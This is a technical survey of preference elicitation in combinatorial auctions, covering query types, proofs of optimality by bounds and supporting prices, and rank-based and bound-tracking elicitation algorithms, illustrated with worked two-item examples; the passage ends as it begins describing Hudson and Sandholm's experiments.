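# Frugal preference elicitation: finding the best outcome for several parties without learning all their preferences

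## The problem of choosing for several parties with few questions

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want so that someone else can choose well on their behalf. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, by Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, gives the examples of a shopping agent, which is software that buys things for one user, and an auctioneer, who has to deal with many bidders at once. When there are several parties, each knows its own preferences, but the chooser, or elicitor, starts out knowing almost nothing and has to find a single outcome for them all. The elicitor can ask the parties questions one at a time and use each answer to decide what to ask next. Frugal elicitation stops once the answers settle which outcome is best, even if the parties could have said much more.

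An ordinary auction for a single item can find the best outcome without learning all the bidders' preferences. Parkes (2006), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, gives an example with three bidders who value an item at 10, 8 and 6. The price rises until it passes 8, when the second bidder drops out and the item goes to the bidder who values it most. The auctioneer never learns that the winner would have paid up to 10, and the third bidder need not bid at all. With one item, this saves bidders little effort, since each has only one number to report. The problem becomes serious when there are many items and the value of one item to a bidder depends on which others they get.

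### The auction model

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on combinations of items as well as single items. According to Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, buyers and sellers have used such auctions for truckload transport, bus routes, industrial procurement and radio spectrum, usually because some items are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A mobile phone operator may pay extra for licences in two adjacent cities because its customers want to roam between them. Items can also be substitutes, worth less together than separately. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, use shoes as an example of both. A left and a right shoe are complements, while two pairs are substitutes for someone who needs only one.

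In the standard model one auctioneer has a set M of m different, indivisible items, and n bidders want them. A bundle is any subset of M. Bidder i has a valuation v_i, a function that gives the amount v_i(S) the bidder would pay for each bundle S, with v_i(∅) = 0 for the empty bundle. An allocation (S_1, …, S_n) gives each bidder one bundle, possibly empty, and never gives the same item to two bidders. The optimal allocation is the one that maximises the sum of the bidders' values,

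v_1(S_1) + v_2(S_2) + … + v_n(S_n),

which economists call social welfare. This goal fits best, as Blum and colleagues remark, when the auctioneer has no financial interest of its own: a government agency, say, or a manager dividing resources among projects. They also offer a less obvious reading of the two-bidder case, in which one "bidder" is a shopper and the other stands for a marketplace with its discounts and package deals. Dividing the items then amounts to deciding which ones the shopper should buy.

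This model rests on several assumptions. First, values are private, so nothing one bidder knows would change what another is willing to pay. That is doubtful for some of the best-known applications. Parkes observes that the worth of a spectrum licence depends partly on population demographics and technology, which are the same for every bidder. Second, each bidder cares only about the items it receives. If bidders also cared who got the rest, each would need a value for every way of dividing the items, which Cramton and colleagues put at n^m numbers instead of 2^m. With three bidders and ten items, this is 59,049 instead of 1,024. Finally, adding up the values makes sense only if they share a scale. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, follow the usual practice of measuring them in money, and Parkes adds the assumption that no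 bidder runs into a budget limit.

Free disposal is the assumption that extra items never lower a bundle's value, because a bidder can always throw the surplus away. Formally, if S is contained in T, then v_i(S) ≤ v_i(T). This assumption turns one answer into information about many bundles. If a bidder values a set of ten items at 50, then no bundle drawn from those ten can be worth more than 50. Hudson and Sandholm point out that without some such link between bundles, any bundle the elicitor had not asked about might have an unlimited value, so an elicitor who asks only for the values of bundles would have to ask about every one.

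Their paper also contains a two-item auction small enough to work through by hand. The items are A and B, and AB is the bundle of both. Bidder 1 values AB at 8, A at 4 and B at 3. Bidder 2 values AB at 9, A at 1 and B at 6. The items are complements for both bidders, since each values the bundle at more than 7, the sum of its values for the separate items. Under free disposal, handing out a leftover item never reduces the total value, so the elicitor can ignore allocations that leave an item unsold and consider only the remaining four.

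| Bidder 1 receives | Bidder 2 receives | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| AB | nothing | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| nothing | AB | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| A | B | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| B | A | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The optimal allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 10. Both bidders value the pair most, but neither gets it. If the auctioneer had accepted bids only on the pair, bidder 2 would have won it, for a total of 9.

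### Reasons to ask little

Full revelation, in which every party reports its whole valuation, takes six numbers in this example, three from each bidder. In general, m items give 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, so the number of values each bidder must report roughly doubles with each additional item. Ten items give 1,023 bundles, and thirty give 1,073,741,823. A bidder who reported one value per second without stopping would need about 34 years to value every bundle of thirty items.

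One second per value is far too optimistic for many of the settings where people want to use these auctions. Parkes notes that an airline bidding for airport landing slots would have to solve scheduling, marketing and revenue-management problems to work out what one combination of slots is worth to it. Finding even a single value can therefore take a lot of work, in addition to the problem of how many bundles there are. *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2002) distinguishes the effort of working out values from the effort of communicating them, and adds that bidders may want to keep their valuations private. A firm that meets the same rivals in auction after auction has good reason not to reveal what every bundle is worth to it.

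A compact bidding language, a notation that describes a valuation without listing every bundle, can shorten the message when the valuation has a simple structure. The bidder must still work out the whole valuation and disclose it. In practice, according to Hudson and Sandholm, bidders faced with even a moderate number of items do not bid on every bundle, but guess which ones matter. They spend effort on some bundles they would not win and leave out others they would have won, so the final allocation may not be the best one.

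### The kinds of question

The simplest question is the value query, "What is this bundle worth to you?" Asked about A, bidder 1 answers 4. Bidders who know their values only roughly can answer easier questions. For example, they can say whether a bundle is worth at least 100, or give an upper or lower limit and tighten it later if the decision depends on it.

A party answers an order query by saying which of two bundles it prefers. If asked to compare A with B, bidder 1 picks A and bidder 2 picks B. Such comparisons can be much easier than naming a sum of money, but they are not enough by themselves to find the optimal allocation, because they don't show how one bidder's values compare with another's. If bidder 2 valued the pair at 20 instead of 9, every order query would get the same answer, but the best allocation would give both items to bidder 2.

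A rank query asks a party which bundle holds a given place in its whole list of preferences, such as second. Bidder 1, whose first choice is AB, would answer A. Hudson and Sandholm call these questions somewhat unrealistic, since a bidder would probably have to evaluate and sort every bundle before answering one. A United States patent, *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (2010), describes a less demanding form in which the auctioneer goes down the list one bundle at a time, asking what the bidder would want next if it could have none of the bundles it has already named.

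In a demand query, the elicitor quotes prices and asks the bidder which bundle it would buy. The bidder answers with a bundle that maximises its value for the bundle minus the price. If A costs 2 and B costs 5, bidder 1 gains 4 − 2 = 2 from A, gains 8 − 7 = 1 from both, and would lose 2 on B alone, so it answers A. Here each item has its own price, and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. The elicitor can also set prices per bundle. If the pair cost 5 while the single items kept their prices, bidder 1 would gain 3 from the pair and switch to it.

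Demand queries are considerably more powerful than value queries. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, proved that demand queries with item prices can always replace a value query, and that the number needed is polynomial in the number of items, the number of bidders and the number of digits in a value. But replacing a single demand query can take exponentially many value queries.

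The two-item auction shows how the first replacement can work. Suppose the elicitor wants to know what the pair AB is worth to bidder 1. It can make A free and vary the price of B. Bidder 1 will add B to its purchase as long as B costs less than 4, because it values the pair at 8 and A alone at 4. The elicitor finds this threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. It then finds the value of A in the same way, with B priced too high for the bidder to buy, and adds the two results to get 8. For a larger bundle, it would add the items one at a time.

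Demand queries are powerful but can be hard to answer, so the number of questions is only a rough measure of the bidder's effort. The answer is a short list of items, but to find it the bidder may have to consider a great many bundles. The question may also be long. A query with a price for each item contains m numbers, while one with a separate price for every bundle contains as many numbers as a full valuation. A procedure that asks few questions could in principle leave the bidder with most of the work of full revelation, so any claimed saving depends partly on which questions the elicitor asked and how hard they were to answer.

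### What elicitation has to achieve

An elicitation procedure is a rule that fixes the first question, chooses each later question and the party who must answer it based on the answers so far, and eventually stops and outputs an allocation. Let V be the set of valuation profiles (one valuation for each bidder) that the elicitor initially considers possible, such as all those that satisfy free disposal. The procedure solves the elicitation problem on V if, for every profile in V, it outputs an optimal allocation, meaning one whose total value no other allocation exceeds.

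The definition requires a correct outcome but does not require the elicitor to identify the valuations. If two different profiles produce the same answers, the elicitor may stop without telling them apart, provided that the allocation it announces is optimal for both. A set of answers is a certificate if one allocation is optimal for every profile consistent with them, and the elicitor's task is to collect a certificate with few questions. The definition assumes truthful answers, which suitable payments can encourage. For unrestricted valuations, the communication needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of items, so a saving is not guaranteed on every problem. Hudson and Sandholm therefore judge a procedure by how far it reduces the number of questions below what full revelation requires.

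This way of posing the problem dates from 2001. Until then, computer scientists working on combinatorial auctions had mostly studied winner determination, the computationally hard problem of finding the best allocation once the bids are in. That work fitted naturally with one-shot bidding, where bidders submit everything at the start and a program computes the allocation. In the fully revealing version, every bidder evaluates and reports every bundle. In a four-page conference paper, *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Conen and Sandholm (2001) proposed that the auctioneer instead ask bidders for more information only while it was still needed to find a good allocation.

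Interactive auctions are older than selective elicitation. Designs from the late 1980s onwards let bidders revise their bids as they watched the auction develop, and by 2001 there was an active literature on auctions with rising prices. Blum and colleagues treat these ascending auctions as a special case of elicitation, in which every question is a demand query and prices can only go up. Selective elicitation drops that restriction, so the auctioneer can mix different kinds of question, ask them in whatever order seems most useful, and use one bidder's answers to decide what to ask another. The later patent extends the idea to procurement, where the buyer might ask a supplier what discount it would give for a guaranteed minimum of business. The 2001 paper gave algorithms but did not test how many questions they would save. Hudson and Sandholm ran experiments to measure this the following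 year.

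## How partial answers can prove an outcome optimal

An elicitor can stop once the answers it has received form a certificate, so it needs a way to test for one using partial information. The simplest test uses bounds on values. Another uses prices and includes the bounds test as a special case.

### Proof by bounds

For every bidder i and bundle S, the elicitor keeps a lower bound L_i(S) and an upper bound U_i(S) on the value v_i(S). At the start, every lower bound is 0 and no non-empty bundle has an upper bound. When a bidder answers a value query about S, the elicitor sets both bounds on S to that answer. Under free disposal, the answer is also a lower bound for every bundle that contains S and an upper bound for every bundle contained in S.

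Adding these bounds across the bidders gives bounds on the total value of an allocation. The elicitor may stop when it finds an allocation (S_1, …, S_n) such that

L_1(S_1) + … + L_n(S_n) ≥ U_1(T_1) + … + U_n(T_n)

for every other allocation (T_1, …, T_n). The left side is the least the chosen allocation could be worth, and the right side is the most the alternative could be worth. A tie does no harm, because the elicitor needs only one optimal allocation. Hudson and Sandholm note that an elicitor who wanted to find all the optimal allocations would have to insist on a strict inequality, and would need to ask more.

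Blum and colleagues describe a two-bidder auction in which very little information is enough to prove an allocation optimal. One bidder, a collector, will pay 100 for the complete set of items but at most 50 for any incomplete bundle. The other bidder will pay at most 50, even for the complete set. Giving the collector everything yields a total of 100. If the collector gets anything less, each bidder values its share at no more than 50, so no allocation can beat 100 and the elicitor can stop.

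The elicitor can establish all this with value queries, asking each bidder one question about the complete set and the collector m questions about the bundles that lack one item. For thirty items that makes 32 questions, whereas full revelation by both bidders would take 2,147,483,646. The elicitor never learns what either bidder would pay for smaller bundles, and the complexity of those values makes no difference.

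The proof fails, however, if the second bidder would pay even slightly more for everything. At 51, the upper bound on a split rises to 101, and the test fails even though the collector may still be the best recipient. The elicitor would then have to ask more questions, such as how much the second bidder values each of the m bundles that lack one item. If none of them was worth more than 50, the proof would work again, because the second bidder could only reach 51 by taking everything and leaving the collector with nothing.

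In the two-item auction, bidder 1 values AB at 8, A at 4 and B at 3, while bidder 2 values AB at 9, A at 1 and B at 6. The bounds on each allocation's total value narrow as the bidders answer questions, and the table gives these bounds after each of five answers.

| Answer | A to 1, B to 2 | B to 1, A to 2 | Both to 1 | Both to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_1(AB) = 8 | 0 or more | 0 or more | 8 | 0 or more |
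| v_2(AB) = 9 | 0 to 17 | 0 to 17 | 8 | 9 |
| v_1(A) = 4 | 4 to 13 | 0 to 17 | 8 | 9 |
| v_2(B) = 6 | 10 | 0 to 17 | 8 | 9 |
| v_2(A) = 1 | 10 | 1 to 9 | 8 | 9 |

After the fifth answer, giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is worth 10, and no other allocation can be worth more than 9, so this one is optimal. The elicitor has proved this without asking what B is worth to bidder 1, knowing only that the value is between 0 and 8.

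No four value queries could have done the same, because any four would leave out at least one of those five, and each of the five is needed. Suppose the elicitor knows bidder 1's value for B and all but one of the five. If either bidder's value for AB is missing, it has no upper limit, so giving both items to that bidder might be best. If bidder 1's value for A is missing, it could be 0, and the proposed split would then be worth 6, less than the 9 from giving both items to bidder 2. If bidder 2's value for B is missing, the split might be worth only 4. If bidder 2's value for A is missing, it could be as high as 9, which would make the opposite split worth 3 + 9 = 12.

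Part of this argument holds in general. Hudson and Sandholm prove that an elicitor using value queries must establish an upper bound on the value of the complete set of items for every bidder who does not receive it. If free disposal is the only assumption about valuations, the elicitor can do this only by asking each of those bidders for their value for the complete set.

Bounding each total separately can make the test stricter than necessary. Suppose two allocations both give item C to a third bidder, who might value it at anything from 0 to 20. This uncertainty widens the range of both totals but does not affect which is larger. When Hudson and Sandholm's elicitor compares two allocations, it can set aside any bidders who provably like their bundle in the first at least as much as the one in the second, and use bounds only for the rest.

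This refinement also lets order queries contribute to a proof. In the two-item auction, after the first four answers, the elicitor could ask each bidder to compare A with B instead of asking bidder 2 what A is worth. Bidder 1 prefers A and bidder 2 prefers B, so swapping the items cannot improve the outcome, whatever the amounts are.

### Proof by prices

In the single-item auction with values of 10, 8 and 6, only the first bidder would pay a price of 9. Parkes points out that the auctioneer can safely give the item to the first bidder once it knows that v_1 ≥ p, v_2 ≤ p and v_3 ≤ p for some price p.

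With several items, prices may have to be more elaborate. Let p_i(S) be the price of bundle S for bidder i, so that two bidders may face different prices for the same bundle. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, define a price equilibrium as a set of prices and an allocation (S_1, …, S_n) that together satisfy two conditions. The bidders' condition is that each bidder i gains at least as much from its own bundle as from any other bundle T:

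v_i(S_i) − p_i(S_i) ≥ v_i(T) − p_i(T).

The seller's condition is that no other allocation (T_1, …, T_n) would bring in more revenue:

p_1(S_1) + … + p_n(S_n) ≥ p_1(T_1) + … + p_n(T_n).

Prices that meet both conditions are supporting prices for the allocation. Economists also call them Lindahl prices when they differ by bidder and bundle.

An allocation with supporting prices must be optimal. To prove this, take any other allocation (T_1, …, T_n) and apply the bidders' condition to each bidder i, with T_i as the alternative bundle. Adding up the n inequalities gives

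Σ v_i(S_i) − Σ p_i(S_i) ≥ Σ v_i(T_i) − Σ p_i(T_i).

Adding the seller's condition, Σ p_i(S_i) ≥ Σ p_i(T_i), cancels the prices and leaves Σ v_i(S_i) ≥ Σ v_i(T_i), so the other allocation has no higher total value. Economists call this the First Welfare Theorem.

In the two-item auction, suppose the elicitor charges 3.5 for A and 5 for B, so the pair costs 8.5. Bidder 1 would gain 0.5 from A and lose money on B or on the pair, so it asks for A. Bidder 2 would gain 1 from B and 0.5 from the pair, and would lose money on A, so it asks for B. The two requests do not overlap, and the seller collects 8.5, the most it could get at these prices. The answers to two demand queries therefore prove that this allocation is optimal, which took five value queries before.

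The elicitor now knows less about the bidders than it did after those five queries. It doesn't know any value exactly, and it knows only that the allocation is worth at least 8.5, the sum of the prices. But it has learned how the values compare. Bidder 1's choice shows that the pair is worth at most 5 more to it than A alone, and bidder 2's choice shows that B is worth at least 5 to it, so giving both items to bidder 1 cannot beat the split. The same reasoning shows that the other allocations can't beat it either. With value queries, the elicitor had to find an upper limit on what each bidder would pay for the pair, whereas a demand query needs to limit only the difference between two of a bidder's values.

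Prices for single items do not always suffice. Suppose instead that bidder 1 would pay 3 for the pair and nothing for one item, while bidder 2 would pay 2 for either item and no more for both. The optimal allocation gives the pair to bidder 1. Each item must cost at least 2 to stop bidder 2 from buying, but then the pair costs at least 4 and bidder 1 won't buy it. Pricing the pair at 3 doesn't help if both bidders face the same prices, because the seller could then earn 4 by selling the items separately, which violates the seller's condition.

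Prices that differ by bidder do work. The elicitor can charge bidder 1 a price of 2.5 for the pair and nothing for a single item, and charge bidder 2 2.2 for any non-empty bundle. At these prices, bidder 1 wants the pair and bidder 2 wants nothing. That allocation brings in 2.5, and no other brings in more than 2.2.

Supporting prices always exist when each bidder can face its own price for each bundle, because each price can be set equal to the bidder's value for that bundle. Every bidder then gains 0 whatever it buys, and the revenue from any allocation equals that allocation's total value. But setting these prices requires knowing every bidder's full valuation, and an elicitor who knew that could work out the best allocation directly. The existence of supporting prices therefore doesn't show that an elicitor needs them, and one who asked only value queries might seem to do without them.

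### Why every procedure reveals supporting prices

Nisan and Segal's Proposition 1 states that a procedure always finds an optimal allocation if and only if the parties' messages also determine supporting prices for it. This holds for any kind of question, even if nobody mentions a price. An elicitor that has enough information to be sure an allocation is optimal also has enough information to write down prices that support it.

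One direction is the addition argument above. For the other, suppose the elicitor has stopped and announced the allocation (S_1, …, S_n). Let V_i be the set of all valuations that fit bidder i's answers. For each bidder and each bundle T, define the price

p_i(T) = sup [v_i(T) − v_i(S_i)], taken over all valuations v_i in V_i,

where sup is the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one. In words, the price of T is the most that bidder i could prefer T to its own bundle, given what it has said. The bidder's own bundle has a price of 0, and other prices may be negative.

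The bidders' condition follows from the definition. Bidder i's true valuation is in V_i, so v_i(T) − v_i(S_i) is at most p_i(T). Since p_i(S_i) = 0, rearranging gives the required inequality.

For the seller's condition, take any other allocation (T_1, …, T_n). The revenue it would bring in is

sup [v_1(T_1) − v_1(S_1)] + … + sup [v_n(T_n) − v_n(S_n)].

Each bidder's answers depend only on its own valuation and what it has heard so far, so any combination of valuations from V_1, …, V_n fits the answers. The separate extremes can therefore be reached, or approached arbitrarily closely, at the same time, and their sum is the most by which (T_1, …, T_n) could beat the announced allocation. The elicitor was entitled to stop only if the announced allocation is optimal for every combination that fits the answers, so the sum is at most 0. The announced allocation brings in exactly 0, so no alternative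 brings in more, which completes the proof.

Applying this construction to the five value queries gives the prices below. For readability, the table adds 4 to all of bidder 1's prices and 6 to all of bidder 2's, so that the empty bundle is free. Adding the same amount to all of one bidder's prices affects neither condition.

| | Nothing | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for bidder 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
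| Price for bidder 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

These prices are the elicitor's upper bounds when it stopped. The price of B for bidder 1 is 8 because, as far as the elicitor knows, B could be worth that much to bidder 1. The proposed allocation brings in 4 + 6 = 10, while the alternatives that sell both items bring in 9, 8 and 9, the same figures compared in the test with bounds. Whenever that test succeeds, pricing each bidder's assigned bundle at its lower bound and every other bundle at its upper bound gives supporting prices.

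Nisan and Segal's proof assumes that every party honestly follows its instructions, so prices are needed for the information they carry rather than to influence behaviour. To be sure that bidder 1 should not have B as well as A, the elicitor must know that adding B would increase bidder 1's value by no more than bidder 2 would lose without it. Any number between these two amounts can serve as a price for B. Nisan and Segal connect this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices summarise knowledge too scattered and extensive for anyone to send to a central planner.

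*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives an example in which the agents never mention prices, but their messages reveal them. Two honest agents must allocate a single object, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Agent 1 says "low" if its value is 0 or 1, and "high" otherwise. Agent 2 then decides who gets the object. After "low", it takes the object unless its own value is 0. After "high", it takes the object only if its value is 3. These two one-bit messages always give the object to an agent who values it most. If agent 1 says "low" and agent 2 takes the object, then agent 1's value is at most 1 and agent 2's is at least 1, so a price of 1 supports the outcome. The other three pairs of messages reveal prices of 0, 2 and 3 in the same way.

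The theorem requires each party's answers to depend only on its own valuation and on what others have already said. Nisan and Segal call this condition privacy preservation, although it doesn't prevent anyone from revealing private information. In Parkes's example of what it excludes, a bidder states that its value for A is at least as high as bidder 2's, whatever that may be. If A were the only item and these were the only two bidders, this statement would settle who should get it without revealing any price. The proof would fail because the two valuations could no longer vary independently. In practice, a bidder who knows only its own valuation can't truthfully make such a statement, so the exclusion matters little.

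In an earlier paper, *Price-Based Information Certificates for Minimal-Revelation Combinatorial Auctions*, Parkes (2002) introduced the idea of a minimal information certificate and asked how little bidders need to reveal. He proved that certificates made of prices are necessary and sufficient for computing an optimal allocation in an auction where truthful bidding is each bidder's best strategy. His proof uses linear programming duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value.

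The two-item auction shows how this pairing works. At any prices, the sum of the most each bidder could gain and the most revenue the seller could collect is an upper limit on the total value of every allocation. At 3.5 for A and 5 for B, the sum is 0.5 + 1 + 8.5 = 10, which is the value of the best allocation. At 2 for A and 5 for B, it is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11, which is a correct limit but too high to prove that 10 is the best possible. Supporting prices are those at which the limit equals the value of an actual allocation.

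According to Nisan and Segal, Parkes showed that prices are necessary when the language of communication reveals only what he called "outcome-independent" information. That left open whether another language might prove optimality without prices. Proposition 1 rules this out because it places no restriction on the language. It also covers allocation problems other than auctions, since Nisan and Segal let the parties have values for any set of possible outcomes.

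The result depends on the goal. Segal points out that prices cannot verify an allocation that gives an object to the agent who values it least. Suppose agent 2 would buy the object at some price between 0 and 3 and agent 1 would not. Agent 2 might then value it at 3 and agent 1 at 0, in which case the object should go to agent 1. If the elicitor will instead accept any allocation whose total value is within some small amount ε of the best, prices can still verify it, and the two agents' prices can differ by ε. For example, if agent 2 would pay 8 and agent 1 would not pay more than 9, giving the object to agent 2 loses at most 1.

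### Verifying an outcome and finding it

A short proof of optimality may still be hard to find. Nisan and Segal separate finding a proof from checking it by imagining an oracle that knows every valuation and wants to convince an outsider who knows none. The oracle announces an allocation and supporting prices. Each bidder privately checks that it wants its own bundle at those prices, then accepts or rejects the announcement. Anyone can check the seller's condition. If every bidder accepts and the seller's condition holds, the outsider knows that the allocation is optimal. Computer scientists call this nondeterministic communication. In the two-item auction, the oracle would announce prices of 3.5 and 5, and the bidders would check them by answering the two demand queries.

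A real elicitor has no oracle and must discover such prices, or the right value queries, from the bidders' answers. Finding an optimal allocation takes at least as much communication as verifying one with an oracle's help, because the oracle could always recite the whole exchange and ask each bidder to confirm its part. So if even the oracle's announcement must be long, no elicitor can manage with a short exchange. Worst-case results are based on how long the list of prices may have to be.

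Segal reports that finding an optimal outcome can take exponentially more bits than verifying one, but never more than that, because if the oracle's announcement fits in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible announcements, and the elicitor could try them one after another until every bidder accepted. The gap is small in some settings. For example, when the items are substitutes, an auctioneer can start with trial prices and adjust them in response to demand, and such auctions reach an equilibrium quickly.

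Limiting the elicitor to demand queries makes it no harder to verify that an outcome is optimal, since quoting the right prices is always enough, but it can make finding an optimal outcome much harder. Segal describes a class of problems he and Nisan constructed in which an unrestricted procedure needs a number of bits proportional to the number of items, but any procedure limited to demand queries needs exponentially many queries.

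In the two-item auction, finding the prices is easy. If the elicitor starts at 2 for A and 5 for B, bidder 1 asks for A and bidder 2 asks for both. Since both want A, the elicitor raises A's price. Once A costs more than 3, bidder 2 drops A and the requests no longer overlap. Any price from 3 to 4 for A and any price from 4 to 6 for B together support the allocation, so the elicitor has some room for error.

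With value queries, the elicitor can finish in five questions only if it asks the right ones. After the first four answers in the table, it still has to rule out giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, and it doesn't know either value. If it asks bidder 2 about A, the answer of 1 is low enough to rule that allocation out. If it asks bidder 1 about B first, the answer of 3 means the total could still be as high as 12, so it also has to ask bidder 2 about A, which makes six questions.

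## Choosing which question to ask next

In the two-item auction, the elicitor needed five value queries if it asked the right ones and six if it didn't. Larger auctions offer far more ways to waste questions, so the elicitor needs a rule for choosing the next one, called an elicitation policy. One approach is to work down each bidder's list of favourite bundles until it finds bundles that don't overlap. Another is to track the range in which each value could lie and ask about the values whose ranges still matter to the outcome. Hudson and Sandholm implemented both approaches and counted the questions.

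### Searching down the bidders' rankings

An allocation that gives every bidder its favourite bundle has the highest possible total value. The elicitor can therefore begin by asking each bidder for its favourite, and stop if these bundles don't overlap. They usually do overlap, because under free disposal no bundle is worth more to a bidder than the full set of items. The elicitor then has to consider giving at least one bidder a less preferred bundle.

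Conen and Sandholm arrange the possibilities by rank. A bidder's favourite bundle has rank 1, its next choice has rank 2, and so on down to rank 2^m, normally the empty bundle. A combination is a list of ranks, one for each bidder, so (1, 2) gives bidder 1 its favourite and bidder 2 its second choice. A combination is feasible if no item appears in two of the bundles. The search works like this:

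1. Start a list of open combinations that contains only (1, 1, …, 1).
2. Take the open combination with the highest total value, asking bidders for whatever bundles and values are needed to identify it.
3. If it is feasible, stop and announce it.
4. If not, replace it with its successors, each of which moves one bidder down one rank, and go back to step 2.

Moving a bidder down its own list never increases the total, so every combination the elicitor has not yet opened is worth no more than some open combination above it. If the best open combination is feasible, no remaining combination can beat it. The first feasible combination the elicitor reaches is therefore optimal.

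In the two-item auction, bidder 1 ranks AB first, then A, then B, while bidder 2 ranks AB first, then B, then A. The elicitor takes combinations from the list in this order:

| Ranks | Bidder 1 receives | Bidder 2 receives | Total value | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | AB | AB | 8 + 9 = 17 | No |
| (1, 2) | AB | B | 8 + 6 = 14 | No |
| (2, 1) | A | AB | 4 + 9 = 13 | No |
| (3, 1) | B | AB | 3 + 9 = 12 | No |
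| (2, 2) | A | B | 4 + 6 = 10 | Yes |

To be sure of this order, the elicitor also has to find the values of some combinations that it never takes from the list. After rejecting (1, 2), for example, it has to consider (1, 3), which could be worth up to 14 because bidder 2's third choice could be worth as much as its second. The elicitor must find out what the third choice is worth before it can move on to the combination worth 13. But (1, 3) is impossible whatever the values are, because it gives both items to bidder 1 and item A to bidder 2.

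In a hand calculation, the version that Hudson and Sandholm implemented queries all six values in this auction, although five value queries are enough for a proof.

Conen and Sandholm also describe PAR, a search algorithm that puts off the value queries. It goes through the combinations from the top, and whenever it reaches a feasible one, it keeps it and discards every other combination in which no bidder does better by its own ranking. If no bidder is indifferent between two bundles, the combinations that PAR keeps are exactly the Pareto-efficient allocations, those where no bidder could get a bundle it prefers without another getting a worse one. An extended version, MPAR, then finds the total value of each of these allocations and picks the one with the highest total.

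In the two-item auction, PAR keeps three allocations: the split that gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, and the two that give both items to one bidder. It discards the opposite split because both bidders prefer what they get in the first split. MPAR then compares totals of 10, 9 and 8, which requires only four values. The elicitor avoids a fifth value query, but only by learning both bidders' complete rankings.

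### What "optimal" means for a search

Conen and Sandholm then asked whether another algorithm could find the best allocation with less information. They considered deterministic algorithms, which always make the same choices in the same situation, that find an optimal allocation in every auction. These algorithms can get information about the rankings only by finding the total value of a combination, checking whether it is feasible, and moving one bidder down a rank to reach a new combination.

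Conen and Sandholm use the name EBF, for "efficient best first", for the best-first search in the table. EBF is a family of algorithms that differ only in how they choose between combinations with equal totals. According to one theorem, no competing algorithm needs fewer feasibility checks than every EBF algorithm on every auction. The elicitor must know which bundles the ranks refer to before it can check feasibility, so the theorem is mainly about the use of rank queries.

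The reason is that any algorithm has to check every combination with a higher total than the allocation it announces. If one of these were feasible, it would be a better choice. EBF checks only these combinations and the feasible one it announces, unless there is a tie. In that case, EBF may also check infeasible combinations with the same total as the winner, and another algorithm might avoid some of these checks.

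The theorem on MPAR concerns values instead. No algorithm that finds totals only for feasible combinations needs fewer totals than MPAR. In the worst case, MPAR needs n^m totals, one for every way of handing out all the items. This happens when every item is worth the same to every bidder and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Every such allocation then has the same total, and moving an item helps one bidder only at another's expense.

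For EBF, Conen and Sandholm put the worst case at (2^(mn) − n^m)/2 + 1 totals. There are 2^(mn) combinations of ranks, and n^m of them are feasible allocations that hand out every item. The formula counts half of the other combinations, plus the final allocation. With two bidders and ten items, the limits are 1,024 totals for MPAR and 523,777 for EBF. These limits count totals rather than questions, and the elicitor can reuse a bidder's value in many totals. The two bidders have only 2,046 values between them, and in EBF's worst case they end up revealing all of them.

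These theorems establish optimality in a weak sense, as Conen and Sandholm acknowledge. A rival could ask fewer questions in most auctions without contradicting the theorems, as long as it didn't ask fewer in every auction. The theorems also don't cover elicitors that use other information. With free disposal, an elicitor can prove the outcome of the two-item auction with five values, while the rank search asks for six. This is consistent with the theorem, which only covers rivals that cannot use free disposal to draw conclusions about bundles they haven't asked about.

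Later work on assigning one object to each person uses a stricter standard. *Necessarily Optimal One-Sided Matchings* (2020) studies "next-best" queries, in which the elicitor can ask for someone's k-th choice only after asking for the k − 1 choices above it. It compares the number of queries an algorithm asks with the fewest it would need if it knew in advance which queries were sufficient. An algorithm is α-competitive if it never asks more than α times that minimum.

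By this standard, *Online Elicitation of Necessarily Optimal Matchings* (2021) gives an algorithm with a ratio of 3/2 for finding a rank-maximal matching, which gives as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. It also proves that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a lower ratio. Conen and Sandholm's theorems don't limit how many more questions than necessary a rank search might use, but their search also yields the payments used to encourage truthful answers, without further questions.

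### Keeping a range for every value

The other approach never considers impossible combinations. The elicitor starts with the real allocations and strikes them out as it learns more. Hudson and Sandholm use the following loop, adapted from the 2001 paper that introduced selective elicitation:

1. List all n^m ways of handing out the items. These are the candidates.
2. Stop if only one candidate remains, or if the elicitor knows the exact total of every remaining candidate.
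3. Choose a question.
4. Ask it and update the bounds on the bundle. Pass any increase in the lower bound up to every bundle that contains it, and any decrease in the upper bound down to every bundle inside it.
5. Strike out every candidate that another remaining candidate provably equals or beats, then go back to step 2.

The elicitor strikes out candidates one at a time, so two equally good allocations cannot eliminate each other. If several remain at the end and all their totals are known, those totals must be equal, since otherwise the elicitor would have struck out the allocations with lower totals. It never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier answers.

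The elicitor keeps a network for each bidder, with a node for every bundle, and passes the bounds along its links. It only needs to link each bundle to the bundles formed by removing one of its items, because chains of these links reach every bundle contained in it. For ten items, this takes 5,120 links per bidder. If a bidder says that it prefers one bundle to another, the elicitor adds a link between them and can pass bounds along it too.

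Policies differ in step 3. Hudson and Sandholm compared them in simulated auctions, mostly with two bidders and two to about ten items. They also ran auctions with four items and two to six bidders. They tested every policy on the same randomly generated auctions, and each plotted result is an average over ten of them. They measured the elicitation ratio, which is the number of queries asked divided by the number needed for full revelation.

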